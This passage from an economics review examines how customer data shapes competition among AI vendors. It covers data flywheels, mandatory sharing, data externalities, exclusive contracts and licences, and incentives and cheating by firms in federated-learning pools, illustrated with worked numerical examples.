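When the benefit is 0.6, the incumbent starts with 56% of users but loses them all. A majority share, even with more data, is therefore weak evidence that a firm is entrenched.

Stronger tastes raise the threshold and so help the entrant. An incumbent with the worse basic product can hold its position only by collecting more data than the entrant, which requires a majority of users, including some who would rather use the entrant's product. Those users are harder to keep when their tastes are stronger.

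Halaburda and colleagues find that a greater benefit from data strengthens the incumbent, whereas Hagiu and Wright find that it can weaken the incumbent. Halaburda and colleagues attribute the difference to users' tastes, but the lack of prices in their model probably matters too, because it leaves an entrant unable to pay for data. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant can respond to more valuable data by paying more for it.

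*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) gives another reason why one firm might not take the whole market. In its model, two providers compete for users by making accurate predictions, and each does best by being right where the other is wrong. In equilibrium, neither can have more than two thirds of the market. If one did, the other would have less than half its rival's share and could gain by copying the rival's model and splitting the rival's users. But an entrant that lacks the incumbent's data may be unable to copy its model, so the limit might not hold in that case.

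### Whether data makes a firm compete harder

De Cornière and Taylor (2024) show in *Data and Competition* that more data can lead a firm to offer customers a better or worse deal, depending on how it uses the data. If data lets a firm earn more from each customer, the firm has more reason to attract customers with a good deal, which they call the mark-up effect. Data can also change how profitable it is to give customers a worse deal, which they call the surplus-extraction effect.

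When a firm uses data only to improve its product, only the mark-up effect applies. Suppose a vendor with no running costs charges $15 for a tool worth $20 to customers. If data raises the tool's value to $25, the vendor can charge $20 and leave customers as well off as before. Each new customer now brings in $20 instead of $15, so the vendor will charge a little less than $20 to win more of them.

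Price discrimination has the opposite effect in the model. A supermarket that knows what each shopper will pay can keep list prices high and send shoppers coupons only for products they would not otherwise buy. With better data, it loses fewer sales by charging high list prices, so it offers shoppers a worse deal overall.

Training a model on contributors' logs fits the first case. De Cornière and Taylor point out that this use of data is good for customers in the short run but more worrying in the long run, because an entrant would face a rival that will compete hard. A vendor could also study logs to find which companies depend on its tool and charge them more. This is hard to do with Meta's published prices, which are the same for everyone, but individually negotiated contracts would make it easier.

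### How well the models fit a data discount

In all the data flywheel models above, a firm learns from every customer it serves. AI vendors often do not. The standard business terms at Meta and Anthropic, for example, rule out training on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. Suppose that a leader handles 80% of all coding traffic and may train on 5% of it, while a latecomer handles 20% and may train on 30%. The latecomer gets one and a half times as much training data as the leader, with a quarter of the traffic. Tipping depends on the link between market share and data, and a latecomer can break that link by offering a data discount, at least until the leader offers one too.

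Prüfer and Schottmüller's result also requires exclusive data. Data obtained through a discount is partly exclusive, since each customer can share its own documents elsewhere but no rival gets the vendor's whole collection. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) includes a case with weaker exclusivity, in which a company builds a product on an incumbent's model and may later switch to an entrant's. The company's experience from the first period lowers its costs even if it switches. The incumbent then keeps the company only if the incumbent's model was not too open in the first period, because openness also helps the entrant. Meta's contributors can likewise take their own inputs to a rival, but they may not use the model's answers to train a competing model.

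None of the models of two competing firms lets the entrant buy similar data elsewhere or generate it. A data-for-discount offer doesn't prevent the entrant from doing either. According to Hagiu and Wright, better AI and public datasets removed most of the value of unique customer data in speech recognition. A developer of coding models might likewise replace logs with programming exercises that a computer can check, but a developer of medical models would find this harder.

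Technology is mostly fixed in these models, but technical progress could help either the incumbent or the entrant. Hagiu and Wright consider a learning curve that is flat until a firm has some minimum amount of data, then rises, then levels off. If neither firm has reached the minimum, a technique that lowers it for both helps the incumbent, which will reach it first. If both have passed it, a technique that lets them finish learning with less data helps the entrant, because it shortens the incumbent's lead.

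Customers' expectations probably matter less for models that businesses buy by the token, because a developer who can change vendors by editing the model's name has little reason to worry about which vendor others will choose next year. They matter more to a company that has trained its staff on one tool and connected it to its internal systems.

### Predictions for mandatory data sharing

If a regulator forced an incumbent to share its data, an entrant would have less reason to pay for its own. Hagiu and Wright show that forced sharing can leave customers worse off. In the coding example, suppose both firms know the incumbent must hand over its data after the first year. The entrant no longer sells below cost, because it will get the data anyway. The table gives the total benefit per customer in today's money, compared with buying the incumbent's product at cost without the improvements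 from data.

| Entrant's advantage apart from data | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $64 | $91 |
| $2 | $100 | $92 |

If the entrant is $1 better, sharing helps customers, since without it the incumbent would keep the market and charge a large margin. If the entrant is $2 better, then without sharing it would win in the first year by selling at $8 below cost. With sharing, it waits, and customers pay the incumbent $8 above cost for a year. Sharing still raises total value, but the two firms gain more than the total increase, so customers are worse off. A regulator that wanted to help customers would therefore need to know how far behind the entrant was, and Hagiu and Wright conclude that sharing works best when the entrant is far behind. Unexpected sharing would avoid the problem, but a regulator is unlikely to be able to surprise the same industry twice.

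Prüfer and Schottmüller are more favourable to sharing. If both firms can use all the data, the leader no longer innovates more cheaply than its rival, and the market need not tip. They also find that sharing does not reduce the leader's incentive to innovate. Sharing can still be wasteful because two firms pay for similar improvements, but their numerical results suggest that the benefits exceed this waste when data is important enough to innovation.

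Halaburda and colleagues compare sharing data once with sharing it continually. If the incumbent shares its existing data when the entrant arrives, the firm with the better basic product eventually takes the whole market, including users who would have preferred the other product. If both firms share all new data in every period, both survive, and in the numerical example the entrant holds a steady 55% of the market. They treat continual sharing as an ideal benchmark, because it would require firms to give up their intellectual property permanently and would raise privacy and security problems that the model omits.

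These more favourable results leave out the cost of collecting data. In both models users generate data for free, so a firm that must share it has no spending to cut. A vendor that pays for data with a discount can cut the discount. If Meta had to give its contributors' logs to Anthropic and OpenAI, it would bear the whole cost of the discount while its competitors got the same data for free. It would probably reduce or withdraw the discount, leaving fewer logs to share.

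The effect of sharing data also depends on how the recipient uses it. In de Cornière and Taylor's framework, an entrant that receives more data offers customers a better deal if it uses the data to improve its product. If it uses the data to work out what each customer will pay, sharing can make both firms' offers worse.

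## Models of what customer data sells for

To overtake an incumbent by buying data, an entrant needs customers who will sell it. Customers may sell their data for much less than the harm the sale causes, because their data overlaps. A company that shares its data also reveals something about similar companies, which then have less left to protect. Economists call the effect of one party's data sharing on another a data externality.

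### Two insurers with the same method

Suppose two rival freight insurers have independently developed the same method for spotting inflated claims, and no other insurer has it. Both use the same AI vendor. If either lets the vendor train on its claims work, every other insurer that uses the vendor's next model will gain most of the method. An insurer loses $10 million if it shares its own data, and $8 million if only the other insurer does.

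The vendor must pay the full $10 million to be sure of getting the first insurer's data. That sale costs the second insurer $8 million, so it loses only $2 million more by selling its own data and will accept $2 million for it. The vendor pays $12 million in total for data whose disclosure costs the two insurers $20 million. If the data is worth $15 million to the vendor, the deal goes ahead. The vendor gains $3 million, the first insurer breaks even and the second loses $8 million.

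The vendor might pay even less. If each insurer expects the other to sell, each will accept $2 million, for a total of $4 million. Neither insurer gains by refusing alone. If they negotiated together, they would ask for $20 million and the vendor would not buy.

A vendor with one public price, like Meta, can't offer one customer $10 million for its data and another $2 million. But customers with little to lose tend to accept first, and their logs leave the others with less to protect. Now that a double-digit percentage of coders use Meta's contributor tier, a software company may reasonably assume that Meta has already seen most of its ordinary practices.

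### How correlation lowers the price

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, build a general model of this. A platform wants to predict something about each user, and users dislike being predictable. If the platform's prediction of a user improves by some amount, the platform gains that amount and the user loses *v* times as much. The platform therefore has to pay each user *v* times the extra improvement that comes from that user's own data. It pays nothing for what it has learned about the user from other people. For two users whose characteristics have a correlation of *ρ*, the price of each one's data is

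*v* × (2 − *ρ*²)² / (2 × (4 − *ρ*²))

when the platform buys from both. The table sets *v* to 1.

| Correlation | Price per user | Total price | Loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

When two users' data have a correlation of 0.9, the platform pays each user about a third of the value of the privacy they lose. It pays less for both users' data (0.44) than it would for one user's alone (0.50). The platform will buy from both even if the users value their privacy 2.8 times as much as it values the information.

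The damage can be worse when users differ, because those who care little about privacy always sell, at the expense of those who care a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups of ten users. In the first, *v* is 0.9 and users have a correlation of 0.05 with each other. If *v* is 5 in the second group, the paper's conditions imply that a correlation of 0.08 between the groups is enough for the data market to do more harm than good overall.

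Competition between platforms does not solve the problem in this model. Some users may move to a second platform so that other people's data reveals less about them, which can raise the price of data. But they then lose the benefits of being on the same platform as everyone else.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted mediator that would collect everyone's data and transform it, so that the data of those who sell reveals nothing about those who don't. This might work for advertising profiles but looks less promising for a general coding model, since the vendor wants the logs largely for the patterns that many companies share.

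### Large numbers of sellers

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. The intermediary pays each consumer only for the harm that the consumer's own data adds, given everyone else's. As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each falls towards zero and the total stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to that number. By the paper's formula, if consumers know their own tastes and those tastes have a correlation of 0.8 between consumers, buying data from 100 of them costs about 40% as much in total as buying it from one.

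When an intermediary has to win over consumers one at a time, as the vendor did when it paid $12 million, the total cost keeps growing, but much more slowly than the intermediary's revenue.

Payments fall towards zero only if the intermediary removes consumers' identities. If the producer can see who each consumer is, each can sell data that nobody else can supply, and the payments do not disappear. Training a general model is more like the anonymous case, because the vendor rarely needs to know which company a coding technique came from. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) similarly puts the marginal value of one work in a massive training corpus at close to zero in many cases, though collections can be valuable if they are exclusive, recent or well curated. The gap between Meta's two prices could therefore understate both what all the logs together are worth to Meta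 and what its customers lose collectively.

### When sharing hurts a business and when it helps

These models are mostly about personal privacy. A business suffers the same kind of loss if it knows something its competitors don't, the vendor's model learns it, and the competitors can then get it from the model. The insurers' method meets all three conditions, but a routine fix to a login page causes no such loss because every competitor can already write one.

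Sharing can also benefit others. Suppose 100 clinics in different towns use the same diagnostic model. Sharing records costs a clinic $300 in legal work and makes the model worth $10 more to each clinic. The total benefit is $1,000, but the clinic that shares receives only $10 of it, so it will ask for $290. The vendor will pay if it can recover the money by charging all the clinics more for the better model. If it can recover only $250, a quarter of the benefit, the clinic won't share its records and everyone is worse off. A clinic whose own patients would benefit by more than $300 should share for nothing, and might even pay the vendor to train on its records.

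Bergemann and colleagues express both cases in one equation:

intermediary's profit = total gain to everyone − sum of data externalities

When the vendor pays the insurers $2 million each, the total gain is 15 − 20 = −$5 million, and the externalities are −$8 million for each insurer, or −$16 million. The vendor's profit is therefore −5 + 16 = $11 million. The trade is profitable despite the total loss because the externalities are harmful. Helpful externalities can make a trade unprofitable even when it would produce a total gain. A low price for data is therefore not evidence of either too much sharing or too little, which depends on what the data contains and who competes with whom.

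### Discounts or automatic redaction

A vendor can also reduce the harm before it trains its model. *Pay With Your Data*, by Mehta, Manchiraju and colleagues, compares two ways of collecting data. With manual sharing, customers decide how much to share and pay less if they share more. With algorithmic sharing, the vendor's software removes sensitive passages from every customer's data and the vendor trains on the rest.

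When customers vary widely in how much they value privacy, the most profitable manual scheme has just two tiers. Customers who value it less share all their data and get a discount, while the others share none and pay full price. Meta offers a similar choice.

Suppose an AI tool is worth $100 to each early customer, and training on all their data would make it worth $140 to later customers, who are twice as numerous and pay its full value. A fifth of the data is sensitive. The software misses 10% of the sensitive material and wrongly removes 10% of the rest. Early customers' costs of sharing everything are spread evenly between zero and the maximum in the first column. The formulas of Mehta and colleagues then give these amounts per early customer:

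| Highest cost of sharing everything | Vendor's revenue, manual | Vendor's revenue, algorithmic | Customer's gain, manual | Customer's gain, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $360 | $357 | $10 | $1 |
| $80 | $320 | $351 | $10 | $4 |
| $2,000 | $301 | $232 | $0.40 | $16 |

In the middle row, half the customers take a $40 discount under manual sharing. With redaction, the vendor sells to everyone at $92 and gets 74% of all the data. It earns more, but its customers gain less because they no longer receive a discount large enough to persuade the more reluctant among them. In the last row, the material the software misses deters most customers, even though the price falls to about $20. The vendor does better there with manual sharing, although hardly anyone shares.

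If a better product also attracts more customers later, the best manual scheme offers a larger discount, and more customers accept it. A vendor that expects a strong data flywheel should therefore pay more for data.

This model has a single vendor and no data externalities, so each customer's cost depends only on what it shares itself. Redaction also works better for some secrets than others. Software can find passwords and patients' names, but the insurers' method is spread across thousands of ordinary claims decisions and would probably remain in the data after redaction.

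### Who decides how widely data travels

Unlike Acemoglu and colleagues, who worry about too much data sharing, Jones and Tonetti worry about too little. In the numerical example in their 2019 working paper, a firm that sells all its data to others adds 20 percentage points to its yearly risk of losing its market to a competitor. This risk makes firms hoard data, but consumers who own their data do not face it.

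| Who controls the data | Share that other firms can use | Welfare compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who wants the best outcome | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell | 0% | 39.6% |

Even the planner shares only 56% of the data, because sharing reduces consumers' privacy. Firm ownership of data can be better than consumer ownership when firms have little fear of being displaced and privacy matters a great deal, but the difference is under 1% in every case Jones and Tonetti tried.

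These figures are meant as an illustration, not an estimate for any real economy. The Center for Growth and Opportunity objects that the gains from sharing depend on firms being able to use one another's data. Tesla gains nothing from access to Uber's data if it builds its own in such an unusual way that it can't use Uber's. The same problem could arise with coding logs, which record a particular model's mistakes.

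The favourable result for consumer ownership also depends on the assumption that consumers cannot commit to selling their data to only one firm. An AI developer can write that commitment into a contract, and if enough data owners sign, the data may spread no further than if the developer owned it.

### Paying customers to shut out a rival

Competition economists long doubted that a monopolist could profit by paying customers not to deal with a rival. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 from each of 100 customers, and competition would be worth $14 to each of them. Customers lose more from monopoly than the monopolist gains because high prices also deter some worthwhile purchases. Each customer should therefore demand at least $14 to refuse the rival, but the monopolist has only $10 per customer to offer.

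*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) shows how this reasoning can fail when an entrant needs a minimum number of customers to be viable. If the entrant needs 15 of the 100, the monopolist can keep it out by signing up 86. A customer who expects 86 others to sign will also sign for almost nothing, because the entrant will stay out regardless. All the customers would be better off if they refused together. Without a minimum scale, the scheme would fail because the entrant would come in to serve even one unsigned customer.

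Segal and Whinston refined the argument in 2000. A seller that can make different offers to different customers doesn't have to rely on customers' pessimism. If the entrant needs 40 of the 100 customers, the seller can pay 61 of them the full $14 each, which costs $854, and collect a total of $1,000 from all 100. If the entrant needs only 15, the seller would have to pay 86 customers in full, which would cost $1,204, more than the $1,000 it would collect.

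A seller can pay less by approaching customers one at a time. Rasmusen and colleagues give an example in which the seller needs 90 signatures out of 100. It pays the first 70 customers $14 each, or $980 in total. The last 30 can see that the seller would pay full price for the 20 signatures it still needs, so holding out is pointless and they sign for nothing. As with the two insurers, each deal lowers the price of later ones.

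Landeo and Spier (2008), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested this kind of situation in an experiment. Exclusion was more common when the seller could make different offers to different buyers and the buyers could talk to one another. When the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, communication between buyers made exclusion less likely. Secret offers also weakened the seller's power to exclude. A public discount on the same terms for everyone, like Meta's, therefore looks like a poor tool for exclusion. Privately negotiated data licences allow different offers, but these are often secret, which would make exclusion harder.

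In their reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen and colleagues stressed that such exclusive contracts are normally unprofitable and exclude rivals only under limited conditions. The contracts can also benefit consumers, as in the model in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive?* (Gratz and Reisinger, 2011), where they lower final prices.

### Exclusive data and data that customers can sell twice

An entrant may need a minimum amount of data as well as a minimum number of buyers. Suppose 100 customers hold 1,000 records each, and nobody will buy a model that errs more than 20% of the time. On the illustrative learning curve, an entrant needs 40,000 records, or 40 customers' data. An incumbent can therefore keep the entrant out by getting exclusive rights to 61 customers' data. With the same $10 profit and $14 full compensation per customer as before, this is profitable even if the incumbent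 compensates all 61 in full. But if the entrant can get 30,000 equally good records elsewhere, it needs only ten customers' data. The incumbent then has to sign 91 customers, at a cost of up to $1,274, which is more than its $1,000 profit.

An incumbent may be able to pay less for exclusive rights to a customer's data than for the customer's promise not to buy from an entrant. A customer that signs away only its data can still buy the entrant's product if the entrant succeeds, so it loses by signing only if its own signature keeps the entrant out. Each customer therefore has reason to accept a small fee and hope that others refuse.

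If customers may sell the same records to every vendor, this strategy fails. Even if the incumbent signs all 100 customers, the entrant can still buy from any 40 of them. The entrant might even pay less than the incumbent did, because the data externality that lowers the price for the first vendor can lower it further for the second. Once others can get the insurers' method from one widely used model, letting a second vendor train on the same data does the insurers little more harm.

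Logs of a model in use differ from existing records because a request sent to one vendor usually isn't sent to another. Suppose each of the 100 customers produces 1,000 logs a month and the entrant needs 40,000. If a discount draws 70% of the traffic to the incumbent, the entrant can get only 30,000 logs in its first month, even if every customer shares everything. The entrant can wait longer or offer its own discount, so the incumbent's discount makes entry slower or more expensive but doesn't block it by contract. A discount available only to customers who sent all their work to one vendor would be much closer to exclusive dealing, for which competition law has its own tests. Meta's contributor tier has no such condition.

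### Exclusive licences for AI training

It can be unclear how exclusive a publisher's licence is. ProMarket describes OpenAI's agreements with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, and Amazon's with the New York Times, as exclusive. But *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* cites a 2024 deal in which Reddit licensed its data to Google for a reported $60 million. OpenAI's agreement with Reddit therefore can't be exclusive in the sense of keeping the data from all competitors.

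A non-exclusive licence can still keep small developers out if only the largest can afford it. Peukert (2025) argues in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* that licensing will concentrate both AI and publishing unless all developers can get access on non-discriminatory terms. Fagan (2026) suggests intervening less often, with a standardised, non-exclusive licence only where owners are likely to withdraw valuable material and bargaining fails.

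Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, see less of a problem because developers can get training data from open sources or buy it in thriving markets. *Competition in GenAI*, by the think tank cep, reports that exclusive deals between major AI labs and publishers have proliferated, but that foundation models have become more competitive than cep had expected. Both observations fit the theory if general text is so abundant that a few exclusive licences cannot leave an entrant below its minimum scale.

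Specialised fields could be different. If five clearing houses hold all the useful records of a type of trade and an entrant needs data from two, an incumbent can shut it out with four exclusive contracts. But each clearing house would know that its own decision might determine whether the entrant is shut out, and the five could easily talk to one another, so they would probably charge far more for exclusivity than a thousand small software companies would.

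## Models of data pooling among competitors through federated learning

Five clearing houses that hold most of the useful records in their field could train a model together instead of selling the records to an AI vendor. With federated learning, each would keep its own records and share only model updates. But each would be tempted to free-ride on the others' data, which happens even among organisations that don't compete, and any data it contributed would also help its competitors.

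### Why members stop collecting data

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, give each member a simple payoff:

payoff = value of the model's accuracy − cost of the data contributed

Suppose ten hospitals in different cities each want a model that reads scans. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $64,000 to a hospital, and each scan costs $25 to label. On the illustrative learning curve, a hospital working alone should stop at 16,000 scans, because labeling another thousand would cost $25,000 and add accuracy worth only about $24,000. It spends $400,000 and gets a model with 75% accuracy, worth $4.8 million, so its payoff is $4.4 million.

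Now suppose the ten hospitals agree that each gets the model trained on all their scans. Once the pool has 16,000 scans, another thousand would be worth $240,000 to the hospitals together, but still only $24,000 to the hospital that pays for them. No hospital labels more scans, so the pool ends up no larger than what one hospital would have collected alone. If one hospital has slightly lower costs than the rest, it does all the labelling and the other nine contribute nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding. They warn that a law requiring makers of driverless cars to share their driving data could likewise fail, because each company would collect less.

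The problem is smaller for records that firms generate anyway. A bank will keep processing payments even if a pool might use the records. To join the pool, it still has to clean the data, pay lawyers and accept some privacy risk, but these burdens are probably smaller than the cost of creating data from scratch.

### Better models for bigger contributors

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a rule that needs no payments. The organiser of the pool gives each member a model whose accuracy depends on how much data the member contributed. For the ten hospitals, the rule works like this:

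| Scans contributed | Model the hospital receives |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,000 | As accurate as one trained on its own scans |
| 16,000 to 53,400 | 0.39 points more accurate for each extra thousand scans |
| 53,400 or more | The full model, trained on everyone's scans |

A hospital would label 16,000 scans anyway, so the organiser offers nothing extra for those. It rewards each additional thousand scans with just over $25,000 worth of accuracy, barely enough to make labelling them worthwhile. The organiser can't promise a model better than the one it has, which limits how many scans it can encourage hospitals to contribute. When all ten hospitals contribute 53,400 scans each, the pool has 534,000 and the full model is 89.6% accurate, exactly what the rule promises for that contribution. Every hospital therefore receives the full model, and the weaker models serve only to deter hospitals from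 contributing less.

| Arrangement | Total scans | Accuracy | Payoff per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital trains alone | 160,000, unshared | 75% | $4.4 million |
| Everyone gets the full model | 16,000 | 75% | $4.4 to $4.8 million |
| Best outcome for the hospitals | 101,000 | 84.2% | $5.1 million |
| Accuracy rule | 534,000 | 89.6% | $4.4 million |

The rule maximizes the data collected from members who are free to leave, but they end up no better off than if they had trained alone. Each hospital gets about $934,000 worth of extra accuracy and spends the same amount on extra scans. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the gains from cooperation go to the people who use the model, such as patients.

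The outcome depends on who writes the rule, because in the model the organiser publishes it and members can only accept or refuse. Hospitals that ran the pool themselves would want about 101,000 scans and would keep the gains. An AI vendor that ran the pool under the accuracy rule, and was allowed to keep a copy of the resulting AI system, would get one trained on 534,000 scans without paying for them.

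The organiser also needs to know what data costs each member. If members can hide their costs, the organiser has to leave them some of the gains to get honest answers. The rule has one large advantage over unconditional sharing. It can work when data is too expensive for any member to start alone, because enough members can share the cost. But a pool in which nobody contributes is then also an equilibrium, since no member would gain by changing its choice alone.

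### Paying by Shapley value

Members could also compensate one another with money. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain, gives each member its average marginal contribution across every order in which the members could have joined.

Suppose three hospitals hold 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000 labelled scans, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000 to each of them. The large hospital's own model is 71.9% accurate and worth $719,000. If the medium one joins, both get a model with 74.6% accuracy, worth $1,492,000 in total, so the medium hospital has added $773,000. Repeating this for all six orders gives the following contributions, in thousands of dollars:

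| Order of joining | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | 719 | 773 | 758 |
| Large, small, medium | 719 | 799 | 732 |
| Medium, large, small | 826 | 666 | 758 |
| Medium, small, large | 889 | 666 | 695 |
| Small, large, medium | 951 | 799 | 500 |
| Small, medium, large | 889 | 861 | 500 |
| Average | 832 | 761 | 657 |

Each hospital uses the full model, which is worth $750,000 to it. To reach the averages, the small hospital pays about $93,000, with $82,000 going to the large hospital and $11,000 to the medium one. All three are better off than if they had trained alone, unlike the members of a pool that uses the accuracy rule.

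The calculation requires a model for every possible group of members, which means seven models for three members, 1,023 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. Chen and Xu (2024), in *Federated Learning for Data Market*, avoid most of this work by saving each member's updates during training and recombining them to estimate how each group's model would have performed. Members may dispute these estimates when money depends on them.

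Members can also cheat. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) examines members that supply different data for different test models to inflate their measured contribution. If the large hospital secretly bought extra scans for its solo test and scored five points higher on it, the hospital would receive about $17,000 more, although the final model would be no better. The coordinator would struggle to detect this because it never sees the scans in federated learning.

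### When the larger firm loses by joining

Hospitals in different cities can all benefit from a better model. But when participants compete, each contribution to training also strengthens a rival, and *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) points out that rewards based on contributions do not account for this.

Suppose firm A holds 10,000 records and firm B holds 1,000. If each trains a model only on its own records, A's model has an error rate of 28.1% and B's has an error rate of 50%. If they pool their data and both use the resulting model, both have an error rate of about 27.5%. Pooling therefore lowers A's error rate by 0.7 percentage points but eliminates its lead of almost 22 points over B.

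Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, work out when a firm in A's position should accept. In their model, a better AI model lowers a firm's costs, which has the same effect on competition as making its product better. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, their condition for A to join simplifies to

2 × A's improvement > *γ* × B's improvement

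Here *γ* measures how similar the products are, from 0 if customers see them as unrelated to 1 if they see them as interchangeable. With the figures above, A joins only if *γ* is below about 0.06, when A and B hardly compete. B gains from the pool at any value of *γ*.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, study firms that compete on price. Their condition is the same except that 2 − *γ*² replaces the 2, so A is more reluctant. The table shows how many records B needs before A, with its 10,000, will agree to pool:

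| Similarity of products (*γ*) | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,600 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 4,100 | 4,500 |
| 0.8 | 5,600 | 7,100 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov also find that firms are more willing to pool data when the task is hard, because extra records then remain useful even to a firm that already has many.

B might pay A to join the pool. Suppose the price customers will pay for a product rises in step with its accuracy. If *γ* is 0.5, pooling cuts A's profit by 19% and triples B's. B gains almost three times as much as A loses, so it can compensate A and still benefit. If *γ* is 0.8, pooling halves A's profit, and B gains less than A loses. The products are then equally good and nearly interchangeable, so a price war reduces the firms' combined profit, and no payment between them can make pooling worthwhile for both. Meng and colleagues prove more generally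 that side payments help only at intermediate levels of competition. In this example, the payments work for values of *γ* between about 0.06 and 0.78.

Customers do not decide whether the firms pool their data, but Meng and colleagues show that they always benefit from a pool that both firms would join without payment. Customers can also benefit from a pool that the firms reject. When *γ* is 0.8 in the example, pooling would give customers a better product from B and lower prices from A, so they would gain more than ten times what the two firms together would lose.

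In the model of Meng and colleagues, firms that join a pool always contribute all their data, which seems to conflict with the work on free-riding. The firms do this partly because the data costs them nothing, and partly because a firm in the model cannot keep records out of the pool and still train on them privately. A real firm could do that, and would have good reason to if it wanted to stay ahead of its rivals.

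### Terms that preserve a lead

A large firm that would refuse to pool all its data may agree to share part of it in exchange for a smaller firm's data. Tsoy and Konstantinov model two firms bargaining over what fraction of its data each shares, and the smaller firm always shares everything. By their approximate formula, if *γ* is 0.5, A gives B only about 120 of its 10,000 records in return for all 1,000 of B's. A's error rate falls to 27.5% and B's to 48.6%, which narrows A's lead from 21.9 to 21.1 percentage points.

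*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. It looks for a contract that raises every firm's profit by the same percentage and leaves their relative market shares unchanged. The firm with the most data receives everything, and each of the others receives just enough to keep the ratio of the firms' accuracies constant. B would hand over 1,000 records and get back 38, and both firms' profits would rise by about 0.9%. B would still be roughly as far behind A as before, but it has no better offer if A's only alternative is to refuse.

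Under the contract, firms can't gain by understating how much data they hold, provided that returns to data diminish. Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested it by dividing records of hotel bookings on Expedia among simulated firms. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, rising most when predictions were hard and firms were similar in size. But the 8% came from two firms with data in a ratio of five to three, so a pair as unequal as A and B would probably gain less. In some of the ten-firm markets, the largest firm held about 100 times as much data as the smallest, but it could also learn from several other sizeable firms. The contract requires a trusted party to hold copies of the records, which federated learning is meant to avoid. A coordinator might get a similar effect by giving smaller members a weaker model.

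*MarS-FL* (Wu and Yu, 2021) analyzes market shares instead of profits and defines a market as stable if no member of the pool loses more than an agreed amount of market share. Suppose firm A has 80% of customers, firm B has 20%, and a fifth of each firm's customers are willing to switch. A is sure to keep 64% of the market, and it must win 70% of the customers willing to switch to finish with at least 78%. In the model, those customers divide in proportion to each firm's improvement, so A needs 70% of the total improvement. The full pool gives A about 3% of the improvement, and its market share falls to 65%.

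The 65% figure is probably too pessimistic. After pooling, the two firms have equally good models, but customers in the framework still move to B because B has improved more. If those customers split evenly, A would keep 74%, which is still a loss of six points in exchange for a small improvement in accuracy. Wu and Yu find that firms with larger market shares need a larger part of the improvement. This is hard to achieve because a firm with a lot of data usually has less left to learn.

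### Pools that exclude a rival

In a market with more than two firms, some can pool their data and leave others out. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) examines which pools would be stable, meaning that no group of firms could all increase their market shares by breaking away.

Which firms pool their data depends on how customers choose between products. If all customers buy the most accurate product, a stable arrangement always exists, but it may exclude some firms. Suppose three firms have 10,000 records each. If all three pool, each gets a third of the market. If only two pool, their error rate is 23.6% and the third firm's is 28.1%, so the two split the market equally and the third sells nothing. The third firm can't break up the pair, because neither partner would gain by switching to it.

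If less accurate products can still sell, two firms that share data only with each other may not stay together. The excluded firm can offer one of them all its data and ask for very little in return. The firm that accepts then has the most accurate product in the market, and the outsider gains a few customers. The abandoned partner can then make a similar offer, so there may be no stable arrangement, meaning one that no firm wants to leave. Tang and colleagues show that stability returns if firms that pool their data also split their revenue equally, since a firm that is doing well then has no reason to join a weaker partner. However, an equal split leaves these firms little reason to compete and would probably draw the attention of a competition authority.

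This instability may be mild in practice. In one version of the model with many identical firms that all share everything, no breakaway group could raise all its members' market shares by more than about 21%. That version has no diminishing returns and gives no value to a firm's own data. On the illustrative learning curve, if the three firms' market shares were proportional to their accuracy, excluding one would raise each remaining firm's share only from 33.3% to 34%, a gain that legal fees alone might outweigh. Exclusion is therefore a danger mainly in markets where a small difference in accuracy wins most of the customers.

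### Sabotage by members

A member can also contribute bad updates on purpose. Suppose five insurers want to know the average cost of a certain type of claim, and a coordinator averages their figures. One insurer secretly adds $500 to its figure, which makes the average $100 too high. It then subtracts the $100, while the other four set their prices using the wrong number.

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, model firms that want accurate estimates for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals. Each firm can add random noise or a bias to what it sends to the pool. It can also protect itself by giving more weight to its own data, but this isn't enough, because its rivals gain by distorting what they send further as long as it gives the shared average any weight. There is no equilibrium in which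 all the distortions stay finite, so the pool is useless.

One remedy is a fine for sending figures that differ from everyone else's:

fine = *C* × (member's figure − average figure)²

The other members receive the money, so honest members should pay nothing on average. In a pool of *N* members, honesty is an equilibrium if *C* is greater than 1 / ((*N* − 1)² − 1). The threshold is 1/15 with five members and 1/3 with three. With two members no fine works, because both are always equally far from their average and the coordinator can't tell which one lied. Pools of two competitors, which many of the other models study, therefore need another way to check contributions.

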